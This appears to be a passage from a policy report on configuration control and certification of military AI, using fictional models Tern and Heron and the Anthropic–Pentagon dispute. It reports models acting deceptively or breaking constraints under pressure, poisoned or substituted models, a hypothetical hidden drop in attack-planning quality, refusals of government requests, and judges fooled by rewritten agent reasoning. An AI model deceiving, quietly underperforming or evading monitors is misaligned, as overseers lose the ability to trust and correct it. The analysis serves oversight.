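The investigator first establishes which model version was running. The hash of the weights on the drone matches the record, but someone could have reinstalled them since the accident. The hash that the drone calculated at start-up and stored in its flight log is better evidence, and it also matches.

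The sun was 14 degrees above the horizon, the waves were a metre high and the boat was 5 kilometres from land, so the flight's conditions were inside the envelope. But the sun angle was also in the range where Tern 3.2 mislabelled 3 percent of fishing boats in tests, six times the rate under a higher sun.

The approved threshold is 0.80, but the drone was using 0.60. Tern had given the fishing boat a score of 0.71, so it would not have labelled the boat as an attack boat at the approved setting. A technician admits to lowering the threshold in January, after the unit missed a real attack boat. When the investigator reruns the 400 low-sun test cases at 0.60, Tern mislabels 36 fishing boats instead of 12. Other units may have made the same change, so the navy has to check every drone.

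If the record had contained only a version number or only a hash of the weights, the investigator would have concluded that the approved system had failed. If the settings had matched, the investigator would have checked the list of known failures next. If the fishermen had been standing up against the glare, a listed weakness, the investigator would have asked whether operators knew about it and why the safety board accepted it. A failure missing from the list would have meant that the tests had not found it and that other units needed a warning.

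None of this works without the flight log. The record describes the approved system, and the log shows what the drone actually did.

### Model cards, datasheets and bills of materials

The formats for such records come mostly from civilian AI. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet explains who collected the data, how and for what purpose. The same year, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which briefly describe a model's intended use and its test results under different conditions. Hugging Face, a large public library of models, adopted the idea. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) notes that the site displays each model's description file under the label "Model Card", so readers can't tell much about a file's content from the label alone.

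A bill of materials is a list of parts. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) traces the idea from manufacturing to software, where a machine-readable list of components helps organisations track what they are running and where it came from. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. If the navy learned that an enemy had tampered with a batch of boat images, it could search these lists for every model trained on those images. Searching hundreds of prose model cards would take much longer, and some of the cards might not mention the dataset.

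SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for listing software components, now have fields for AI, but few organisations use them. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes this to limited awareness, immature tools, the work of maintaining the lists by hand, and confusion over competing standards. Commercial training platforms such as Google Colab and AWS SageMaker also lack built-in tracking of where data and models came from. The paper recommends generating the lists automatically inside the tools that developers already use. This would probably also make the lists more accurate, since nobody would have to reconstruct the training run from memory.

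### Signatures and start-up checks

Anyone who can replace a model file may also be able to replace the hash stored beside it. To prevent this, the safety board digitally signs the approved hash with a private key, and each drone checks the signature with the matching public key.

A model is most at risk of being substituted when it passes through several organisations. Meiklejohn et al. (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, warn that an attacker could replace a public model with a malicious one, and propose signing as a remedy. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, notes that the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it. In April 2025 it released a tool for signing models of any format or size, described in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). According to the documentation for *model-signing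 1.1.1*, the tool first verifies the signature, then recalculates the hashes of the model's files and compares them with the signed ones.

A user can run this check once, after downloading a model, but a drone should repeat it at every start-up and check the settings file too. With that check, Tern's drone would have rejected the threshold of 0.60 on the day of the accident and loaded a stored copy of the approved settings.

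The tool can also record each signing in a public log that nobody can edit, which helps developers notice if someone has signed a model in their name. A navy would need a private log, because a public one would reveal when it updated its models.

A valid signature does not guarantee that a model is good. Google (2023) acknowledged that signing leaves some questions about a model unresolved, and recommended adding SLSA, a specification for describing how developers built a piece of software. If poisoned images had entered Tern's training data unnoticed, the safety board would have signed the resulting model and every drone would have accepted it.

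The record also needs a signature, or someone could add a "known failure" to it after an accident. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out an industry plan for such tamper-proof records.

### Auditing the fielded system

In a configuration audit, auditors visit units, compare the equipment, files, training certificates and printed instructions with the record, and report every difference. An audit can reveal that a mechanic has fitted a different camera, that an operator never took the Tern course, or that the card taped up in the control room describes Tern 3.1. Start-up checks cover only files, so they will not reveal these problems.

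Auditing a sample takes less work than auditing a whole fleet but can miss scattered changes. Suppose technicians have altered the settings on 5 percent of a large fleet. A random sample of 20 drones has a 64 percent chance of including at least one altered drone, and a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance. Having every drone transmit its hashes at start-up would cover the whole fleet except drones that are out of contact or whose software an enemy has altered to send the expected hashes.

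### What defence rules require

The Department of Defense manual requires a program's test strategy to include model cards and data cards (also called datasheets). Test plans must use data and model versioning to identify how developers have changed the inputs or outputs of AI components over time. Evaluators must also consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for other hardware. The manual's definition of a model card covers intended use and test performance but omits hashes, approvals and expiry dates, so a program could comply with a card that has no reliable link to the file on the drone.

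British rules are stricter about data. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's AI directive, requires teams to record where data came from and to keep all data that influences a model's output under configuration control. Models for real-world use must come with the information people need to judge their risks, which should include known errors and weaknesses. Before anyone reuses or retrains a model, the official who owns the risk must confirm they have access to this information. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point", since many of the supporting tools are still in development.

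Some of those tools have since appeared. According to Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, the handbook Britain's Defence AI Centre published in 2026 includes model card templates. It also calls for system cards, which describe the whole system around a model and its risks, because a model card alone is too narrow. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* offers a system card template that suppliers can complete before a security agency uses their product. The template covers legal, supply-chain, performance, security and ethical matters.

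Contracts determine whether the customer can get the information. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Britain's standard intellectual-property terms were written for patents, designs and technical documents rather than training data, weights and configuration files.

In 2023 the US Army suggested an AI bill of materials for contractors, which would have detailed how they trained their models and what vulnerabilities the models might have. By April 2024, after industry objected, it had dropped the plan in favour of a short summary card, Breaking Defense reported. Young Bang, the Army official behind both ideas, compared the summary to a baseball card. In C4ISRNET's *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (2024), he said it would give some statistics about the algorithm and its intended use. That might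 be enough for an operator, but an investigator could not use it to trace a bad dataset.

Congress has several times considered requiring a software bill of materials for AI. Friedman (2025), in *House lawmakers to mark up major defense policy bill*, reported that a House draft of the 2026 bill would require one. The AI security provision that became law in December 2025, US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), orders a Pentagon-wide policy on threats such as model tampering and supply-chain attacks, with standards for auditing, but does not require a bill of materials.

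A more detailed proposal followed in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026) would bar the Pentagon from signing or renewing a contract for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor had submitted a bill of materials and could supply an updated one within 48 hours of a request. The bill of materials would list each model's version, origin and integrity reference (such as a hash), the history of its training data, the hardware, and who changed which component, when and why. This would have given Tern's investigator nearly everything needed to trace the altered threshold. But it would not have to include known failures or test results by condition, so an operator would still need a model card.

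### How complete are published records?

Most evidence about the quality of these documents comes from public models. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) examined the cards of the 10,000 most downloaded models and the 10,000 most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face as of October 2023. Most were incomplete, and some model cards were slightly altered copies of others. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards and found that popular models tend to have longer ones. However, a longer card may still leave out a model's weaknesses.

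*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90 percent described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but only about 20 percent covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's outputs. About 60 percent described uses for which the model was unsuitable, which is the closest these cards come to the limits of an operating envelope.

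The largest developers' published records are also incomplete. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers of general-purpose models out of 100, found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect changes in the indicators and in the companies assessed. Companies often published test results but gave limited information about their methods and about overlap between training and test data, so readers cannot tell whether a high test score came from the model's ability or from its having seen the answers.

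These studies cover public documents that developers wrote voluntarily, so they cannot show how good military records are. But they suggest that people readily record technical specifications and neglect to record limits and failures unless someone insists.

Even a thorough card is weak evidence that a model works well. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared the cards of 500 models with the models' measured performance and found only a weak positive correlation. A complete record is also limited by the tests behind it. Tern's 12 errors in 400 cases are compatible with a true error rate of about 1.6 to 5.2 percent, and the record contains no error rate for conditions that nobody tested.

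### Who may read the record

Secrecy can keep a model's record from the people who need it. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's directive, a model developed with classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data, and combining many sources may raise the level. A full record reveals much of the same information. It also lists known failures, and an enemy who learned from it that the model makes errors with open wooden boats when the sun is low could send out such boats at that time to provoke a shooting.

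The navy could keep the full record for reviewers and investigators and give operators a short card with the envelope, the main weaknesses and the review date. Software should generate the card from the record and print the version and hash on it. If someone retypes the card, it will eventually differ from the record, and operators will be following incorrect information.

Records are harder to obtain when an ally developed the system. The British directive requires officials to satisfy themselves that foreign-developed AI meets British policy, but the other country may refuse to release its test results, and a commercial supplier may refuse to disclose its training data. Officials then have to rely on the ally's summary, run new tests or do without the system.

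## Can the method handle commercial models and agents with memory?

A commercial supplier that refuses to disclose how it trained a model may still be able to change the model. Configuration control works for a commercial model if the armed force has its own copy and decides when to replace it. If the supplier runs the model, the force has to trust the supplier to keep the approved version in place. Agents with memory are even harder to handle, because their behaviour can change while the recorded version stays the same.

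### Who holds the model

Heron is a fictional language model that a company sells to banks, hospitals and a navy. Naval staff use it to summarise reports about shipping and suggest where to send patrol vessels.

With a hosted model, the supplier runs Heron on its own computers. The navy sends requests over a network and gets back only the answers. It never has the weights, so it cannot calculate their hash or check a signature at start-up the way Tern's drones do. The supplier can replace the weights overnight, so unless the contract guarantees a fixed version, "Heron" may be a different model the next day.

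With a locally installed model, the navy keeps the weights on its own servers, which may have no outside connection. The supplier cannot replace the weights unless someone in the navy installs a new file. But the navy still depends on the supplier to repair the model, because only the supplier has the training data and code. Some arrangements are mixed, such as a copy in a government data centre that the supplier's engineers maintain. The navy then has to find out who can log in and change the files.

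New weights are only one of the changes that can alter Heron's answers:

| Part | Example of a change | Who can make it if Heron is hosted | Who can make it if Heron is local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A retrained version | Supplier | Navy, with a file from the supplier |
| System prompt (standing instructions that come before every request) | "List all options" becomes "List the best three" | Supplier, and the navy for any instructions of its own | Navy or its contractor |
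| Filter (a separate program that blocks some requests or answers) | It starts to block text about explosives | Supplier | Navy or its contractor |
| Tools (programs and databases the model can use) | The ship database adds a new source | Whoever runs the tool | Whoever runs the tool |
| Access | The account closes | Supplier | Nobody, unless the software has a licence that expires |

A new filter could remove the only report that mentions a mine, and the summary would still look complete. A hash of the model's weights would not reveal the change of filter, so the baseline also has to include the prompt, filter, tools and settings.

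The navy can check a hosted model from outside by asking it the same 400 test questions every night. If Heron usually gets 90 percent right, chance alone will move the score by up to about 3 points either way, so a fall to 85 percent would stand out. But if only two of the questions mention explosives, the new filter would lower the score by at most half a point, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

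### What Memorandum 11 requires

The presidential memorandum that ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 also covers suppliers' control over models. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), also called National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. These agencies must ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. They must also ensure that no one can "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

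The last requirement amounts to configuration control. If agencies enforce it, Heron's supplier will have to submit each material change to the navy before making it.

The memorandum's wording about capability goes further than a ban on misconduct, because a supplier whose contract forbids it to switch off a hosted model would still be able to do so. Read literally, the memorandum therefore rules out hosted models for missions unless the government controls the servers. However, it also lets agencies meet the requirement "through contractual clauses or other means", so officials could decide that a contractual promise is enough.

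The memorandum defines robustness, steerability and several other terms, but not "materially modify". Directive 3000.09 likewise leaves "substantially" undefined. A supplier could regard a new system prompt as routine maintenance, while staff might call the change material if it means they no longer see the fourth-best option.

Under other parts of the memorandum, agencies must make the most advanced models widely available "without delay" and had 120 days to revise their procurement processes so that they could quickly bring in models from several suppliers. The Pentagon also aims to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. Agencies can adopt models quickly and still control later changes, but they have less time to establish the baseline that this control protects.

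Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year, such as for testing or mission-critical uses, and must report each one to two presidential assistants within 30 days. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI in national security, including ways to verify that high-security systems meet requirements and to maintain them in service. These methods were due by October 3, but agencies have to publish them only "where appropriate".

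### The dispute over Claude

The memorandum came three months after the Pentagon excluded a major supplier, Anthropic. The Pentagon had begun using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. The government accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to commentary from the University of Oxford. The Pentagon later insisted that the terms allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that the company was a supply-chain risk, which barred the military and its contractors from using Claude.

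The important question for configuration control is whether Anthropic could alter or disable a model in military service. The Arms Control Association reports that Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation then under way overseas.

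Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that only two issues remained in the negotiations: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In August, the company won a parallel case in California, where the court found the government's conduct inconsistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software, because officials had continued to seek a contract immediately after acting against the company. The Oxford commentary likewise says that nobody had publicly established the evidence for treating a disagreement over terms of use as sabotage. Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that Anthropic asked for a rehearing of the Washington case on October 13 and that the case was still open in November.

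The majority's examples show Claude refusing tasks, not Anthropic changing a model after delivery. If a refusal comes from training, it is already in the model when the customer receives it, so testers can measure how often it happens and record the rate in the envelope. If Heron refuses 3 percent of requests to plan a boarding operation, the navy can allow for that or choose another model. Tests before delivery cannot reveal changes the supplier makes afterwards. To prevent those changes, the customer has to control the files and the access to them.

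A contract term is different again, because the model may be able to do the task it forbids. The Pentagon had reason to worry that a supplier might dispute its rights during an operation, but holding the weights locally would not have settled that dispute.

### Replacing Claude

Removing Claude was a very large configuration change. The military had used it to sort and analyse information in the Maven Smart System, its targeting software. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data. A new model in Maven can affect work that used to be spread across all of them.

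In May 2026 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, agreed to supply AI for classified networks, according to Dawn's *Pentagon expands AI partnerships, sidelines Anthropic* (2026). Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that by September 10 about 90 percent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers, and that Maven had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as expecting to finish that month. The South Korean outlet iNews24, citing the BBC, reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had planned to stop by the end of August but was late because Claude was part of several systems. A bill of materials for each system would at least have shown which ones contained Claude.

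Little is publicly known about retesting. In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster". These opinions about convenience and speed do not show how often each model leaves out an important report, or which tasks Claude handled correctly that its replacements do not. The Pentagon may have run thorough regression tests in secret, but no results appear to be public.

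Michael also argued that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Richard and colleagues give another reason to use several suppliers: systems built on the same one or two models can all fail at once for the same reason. But using several models requires more testing. If a command uses one model for 20 tasks, testers have 20 combinations of model and task to examine. With four models they have 80, and every new version of a model adds another 20. A spare model helps in an emergency only if someone has already tested it for the task.

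### A new version can bring a hidden fault

Even an upgrade from the same supplier can introduce an unexpected fault. Suppose the navy uses Heron to plan routes for rescues and attacks. The old version produces a usable plan 90 percent of the time for either purpose. The new version's rate is still 90 percent for rescues but falls to 80 percent for attacks.

Retraining could cause this if it rewarded caution in answers about violence. The new version returns a plan for every attack task instead of refusing, and the poor plans look much like the good ones.

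An ordinary regression test could easily have missed this. If 5 percent of the items in a coding test had the safety framing, the overall score would be 0.95 × 16 + 0.05 × 10 = 15.7 percent, compared with 16 percent if the model treated all items alike. Testers who already suspected a problem could compare the two framings directly, but they would need about 490 independent items for each framing to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 6-point gap.

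This example is invented, but Richard and colleagues cite tests in which many leading models broke their constraints or acted deceptively under pressure, and later generations were not reliably safer. A hidden fault is worse for a commander than the refusals in the Anthropic case, because an officer whose request Heron refuses can ask a colleague, but one who receives a careless list of patrol routes may use it. Regression tests for such models therefore need matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, such as planning the same route for a rescue and for an attack.

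### What a contract should settle

Buyers can require some of this evidence by contract. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), discusses "AI as a service", in which a supplier continuously updates its product, usually through a cloud platform. Traditional procurement assumes a finished product that the buyer can test against fixed requirements, which this arrangement does not provide.

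They do not draft model clauses, but they list matters for a contract to settle. Applied to Heron, these might become:

- **Proof:** The supplier hands over its test results for each naval task, including error rates.
- **Responsibility:** The supplier answers for failures that follow from a change it did not announce. The navy answers for use outside the envelope.
- **Repeat assessment:** Every new version goes through the navy's regression tests before staff use it.
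- **Documents:** The supplier provides what lawyers need for a legal review, and updates it when the model changes.

The terms for a hosted model should also require the supplier to keep a named version available for a fixed period, announce changes to prompts and filters in advance, and leave the old version running for some months so that the navy can return to it.

Goussac and Boulanin also want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, such as acceptable error rates and test procedures, so that companies can design for these from the start. They insist that states be able to test suppliers' claims independently, with their own experts or a trusted third party. Without such testing, the navy might never discover that a supplier had broken its contract. Britain began a pilot of this kind in November 2025, the AI Model Arena, which evaluates models against the defence ministry's benchmarks.

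A company that sells Heron to thousands of customers may also refuse to maintain an old version for one navy. Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge that commercial secrecy limits what buyers can learn.

### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

So far Heron has only answered requests. An agent is a model with tools, often a memory, and a program that lets it take many steps towards a goal. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

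Richard and colleagues examined whether current test methods could fulfil such a promise. They took their 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO publications, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then worked out what each method takes for granted about the system under test. The table gives the eight assumptions they found, with examples based on their scenarios:

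| Assumption | How an agent can undermine it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that protects an attack are both "reassignments", so a test of one says little about the other |
| Testers know what the inputs will be | The agent chooses which sensors and databases to consult |
| The connected systems stay the same | An ally's system joins after certification, with its own rules of engagement |
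| Repeated trials are comparable | Each step depends on the last, so two staffs with the same problem get different plans |
| Past results still describe the system (evidence currency) | The agent's memory changes its behaviour without a new version |
| The objective stays fixed | A change of priorities may reflect new intelligence or a misreading of the commander's intent, and the two look alike |
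| Parts behave together as they did alone | Agents for supplies, strikes and reconnaissance each produce a valid plan, but the plans assume different positions for the same forces |
| A person can supervise the system | Recommendations arrive faster than an officer can check them, and approval becomes routine |

Small errors also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and the steps are independent, it completes a 50-step task without error only about 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). In practice the steps are not independent, because later steps build on an early mistake.

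Testing the parts separately can be badly misleading. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker tried to get unsafe outputs from two models. The attacker succeeded less than 3 percent of the time with either model alone, but 43 percent of the time using both in combination. The experiment involved a deliberate attack rather than a command system, but it shows that approving each model separately is not enough to approve the pair.

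### The memory changes and the version does not

The failure of evidence currency is the most direct challenge to configuration control. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group and passes it from one watch to the next. The agent's memory mixes its inferences with its observations, and the officer taking over cannot tell them apart.

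Suppose Heron does this job. On Monday it reads an unclear report, infers that a trawler is carrying weapons and saves the note "armed trawler". By Thursday the note has influenced several summaries, and a new officer mistakes the note for a sighting. The weights, prompt and tools are the same as in the tests, so every hash matches and nobody orders a retest.

The agent's action depends on the new information it receives, its weights and the contents of its memory. The testers examined the agent with its memory as it was on the day of the test, but after 30 days at sea the officers depend on the agent with whatever its memory then contains. Conventional configuration control keeps the weights fixed but does not cover the memory, so learning drift can occur without any retraining.

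Adding the memory to the list of controlled files would not solve this, because its hash would change with every message, too often for a change board to review each time. Freezing the memory would keep the test results valid, but it would prevent Heron from carrying the picture from one watch to the next, which is its purpose.

### Keeping the evidence current

Richard and colleagues propose first measuring how much an agent's behaviour varies when nothing has changed. Testers run the agent many times on the same task, with the same version, tools and starting memory, and record every step. Suppose Heron recommends sending a patrol vessel after a particular trawler in 40 of 200 runs, or 20 percent. A month later, testers repeat the runs with the memory from the ship, and Heron recommends sending the vessel in 62 of 200, or 31 percent. A difference that large would occur by chance only about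 1 percent of the time, so the memory has probably changed Heron's behaviour.

Smaller changes take far more runs to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 24 percent, testers would need about 1,700 runs with each memory. Many published results in this field do not meet this standard. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

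The navy can also keep a frozen copy of the certified agent ashore, with its original memory, and feed it a sample of the messages the ship's agent receives. If the two begin to disagree, someone investigates. Disagreement does not prove that the ship's agent is wrong, since its memory may contain newer information, such as a vessel having sunk. The copy has to stay frozen because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline.

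To find the cause, testers can delete or alter one memory at a time and run the task again. If removing "armed trawler" brings the rate back to 20 percent, that note is probably the cause. This is practical only if the agent labels each memory with its source when saving it, and deployed systems rarely do. Deleting the note may not undo the damage, because the error can remain in summaries, in other agents' memories and in plans that officers have already approved.

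Once the errors are gone, the navy can re-baseline the agent, which means approving a new reference without erasing everything the agent has learned. For Heron, testers would save a copy of the corrected memory, repeat the tests with it, and record the copy and the results as the reference for later comparisons. They should also keep the original baseline, so that small approved changes cannot add up unnoticed, as they could with Plover.

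Between these tests, the evidence needs an expiry date and someone responsible for renewing it. Heron's test results might lapse after 30 days, after 500 new memories or when the agent gains a new tool, whichever comes first. A named officer would then have to order new tests, restrict Heron to simpler tasks or switch it off, so officials would repeatedly revisit the decision to field it.

Some limits can remain fixed throughout. A separate program can check each action before the agent carries it out and block any that breaks a limit, such as an order to move a convoy's escort without an officer's authorisation. This works for limits that engineers can state precisely, but not for an instruction such as "follow the commander's intent".

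### What remains unproven

Nobody has yet shown that these remedies work together in a military command system. Richard and colleagues inferred the eight weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, and did not run tests themselves. Many of the remedies come from preprints or other fields, such as medicine and nuclear power. Their review covers only public documents, so secret programmes may have solved some of these problems.

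The expiry conditions are the weakest part of the method. Heron's limits of 30 days and 500 memories are invented, and Richard and colleagues name how to choose such thresholds as a primary unresolved issue. One false note about a trawler could matter more than 5,000 accurate weather reports. An expiry date limits how long officers rely on old results, but it cannot guarantee that the results stay true until then.

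The records are also hard to review. An agent can take thousands of steps a day, so testers may need a second model to judge those steps. Such judges are unreliable, and an enemy may be able to manipulate them. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions increased the judges' false positives by up to 90 percent.

They also leave open how much an officer can supervise. Answering that would take experiments with people, which would need a measured baseline of the agent's behaviour to show whether officers trusted the agent too much or too little.

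Until such evidence exists, the navy could clear Heron's memory at the end of each watch and have the outgoing officer check a written summary for the next officer. Heron would then start every watch in the state the testers examined, apart from that summary. However, officers would again be doing part of the work the navy bought Heron to do.

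## Can certification keep pace with wartime fielding?

Certification can keep pace for a narrow model if the test data and the testers are ready before an update arrives. The Pentagon has set a harder target of putting the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their release. It set this target months after cutting most of the civilian posts in its independent test office. The officials behind the policy argue that slow approval also causes deaths, which is true for some systems.

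### The case for speed

In the AI strategy memorandum issued in January (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He tells the Pentagon to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", but he does not define alignment or give evidence for the comparison.

The 30-day rule is slightly weaker than it sounds, because it does not oblige a commander to install every new model. Hegseth tells the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The rule does not specify any test that a model must pass in those 30 days.

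Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the Pentagon must eliminate where they hold up fielding. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can "waive non-statutory requirements" and refer other obstacles upwards. Many rules on testing AI are Pentagon policy rather than law, including Directive 3000.09 and the manual that requires independent test data. Read literally, the strategy lets the board waive these rules and does not require it to publish its decisions.

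In a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth said that such barriers "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. On this view, a late approval can get soldiers killed, just as a shortage of ammunition can. For example, soldiers at Dhahran died while corrected software was on its way to them.

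In his *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress in May, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, wrote that developers in older programmes kept their distance from soldiers and often delivered equipment that was "obsolete upon arrival". The Maven team instead put its engineers alongside the people who would use the system. He credits Maven and a related data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. His statement includes figures for targets, users and time saved, but none for how often Maven identified an object correctly.

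### When the approved model is the dangerous one

The best technical argument for speed is that an enemy adapts, so a model that stays the same can become unsafe. *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French institute Ifri (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from outside AI. Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, from 70 percent to 6 percent during Ukraine's 2023 offensive. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russian drones are gaining avoidance systems and starting to manoeuvre, so the software that guides interceptors has to adjust.

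An official who delays an update is also deciding to keep using the old version. Neither version has complete evidence behind it. The old one has passed its tests, but those tests were based on how the enemy used to behave. The new one may have passed fewer tests, but developers built it for current conditions.

This argument supports quick updates that answer a particular change by the enemy, such as retraining a model to recognize tanks fitted with cages. It gives much less support to the 30-day rule, because that period starts when a company publishes a model, which is unrelated to changes such as new Russian jamming. The new model may still be worth having, since commercial models improve quickly, but delaying it means missing an improvement rather than facing a growing danger. Unless someone tests a rushed update against the enemy's new tactic, nobody knows whether it works any better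 than the old version.

### Who would do the testing?

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), Jordan Kane, a fellow at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute agree with much of the case for speed and call the removal of old barriers overdue. They object, however, that a board can waive a requirement but cannot supply the people, computers and data needed to find out whether a model works.

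Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon relies on suppliers' own benchmarks. In tests by the 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven may be far better now, but Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether the gap has closed. They argue that nobody can say how many of its identifications over Iran were right.

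The obvious body to measure this is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing of weapons. Hegseth ordered its reduction in May 2025. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says a review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and limits the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows what happened to the civilian posts:

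| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| The four areas for air, naval, land and space weapons | 62 | 17 | 28 |

Figures for the office's size before the cut vary. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82 civilians, while a letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), gives 126 authorised posts.

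The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, but the load in the four weapons areas still rose from about four programmes per post to about six. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A halted support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They believed the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach soldiers with undocumented faults. This is the opinion of people whose colleagues had lost their jobs, not a count of faulty weapons, and GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But the concern is plausible, because an official with no background in a type of weapon is less likely to notice a missing test.

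Programmes on the Pentagon's "middle tier", a route for rapid prototyping and fielding, are especially likely to escape attention. Only 15 of about 110 were on the office's list in February 2026, according to Senator Warren's office. Staff worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid operational tests.

A larger cut may follow. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) requests $112.4 million for operational test and evaluation in 2027, down from $336.1 million in 2026. Total research and development funding would rise from $210 billion to $344 billion, so the test budget would fall from $1.60 to 33 cents per $1,000 of the total. Much of the reduction is in live-fire testing, which examines how equipment survives real munitions and matters little for a recognition model. The separate fund for test activities and analysis, which received $76.5 million in 2026,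 would get nothing. Congress had not passed the 2027 defence budget when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the request, and a December 2025 law requires the Pentagon to request enough for the test office to do its job.

Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushing is self-defeating, because operators who see failures nobody can explain stop trusting a system and work around it. They don't measure this effect, and in their main historical example, the Patriot losses of 2003, crews trusted the system too much. Operators can trust a model too little or too much when they don't know where it fails. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, treats building operators' trust as a separate task from acquiring the technology. Replacing models monthly makes that task harder, since an operator may have only just learned the old model's weaknesses when the new one arrives.

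### Four weeks or twelve?

A simple calculation shows when a long approval does more harm than a short one. In this example, units using Wren, the fictional model that picks out military vehicles in drone video, film 100 enemy tanks a week. As the enemy fits cages to more tanks, the share the old version misses rises by one percentage point each week. An update recognises caged tanks and restores the original miss rate. Officials can approve it after 4 weeks or 12.

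During a 4-week approval, the old version misses 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 extra tanks. During a 12-week approval it misses 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78. In general, if the miss rate rises by *g* a week and the units see *n* tanks a week, a wait of *T* weeks costs

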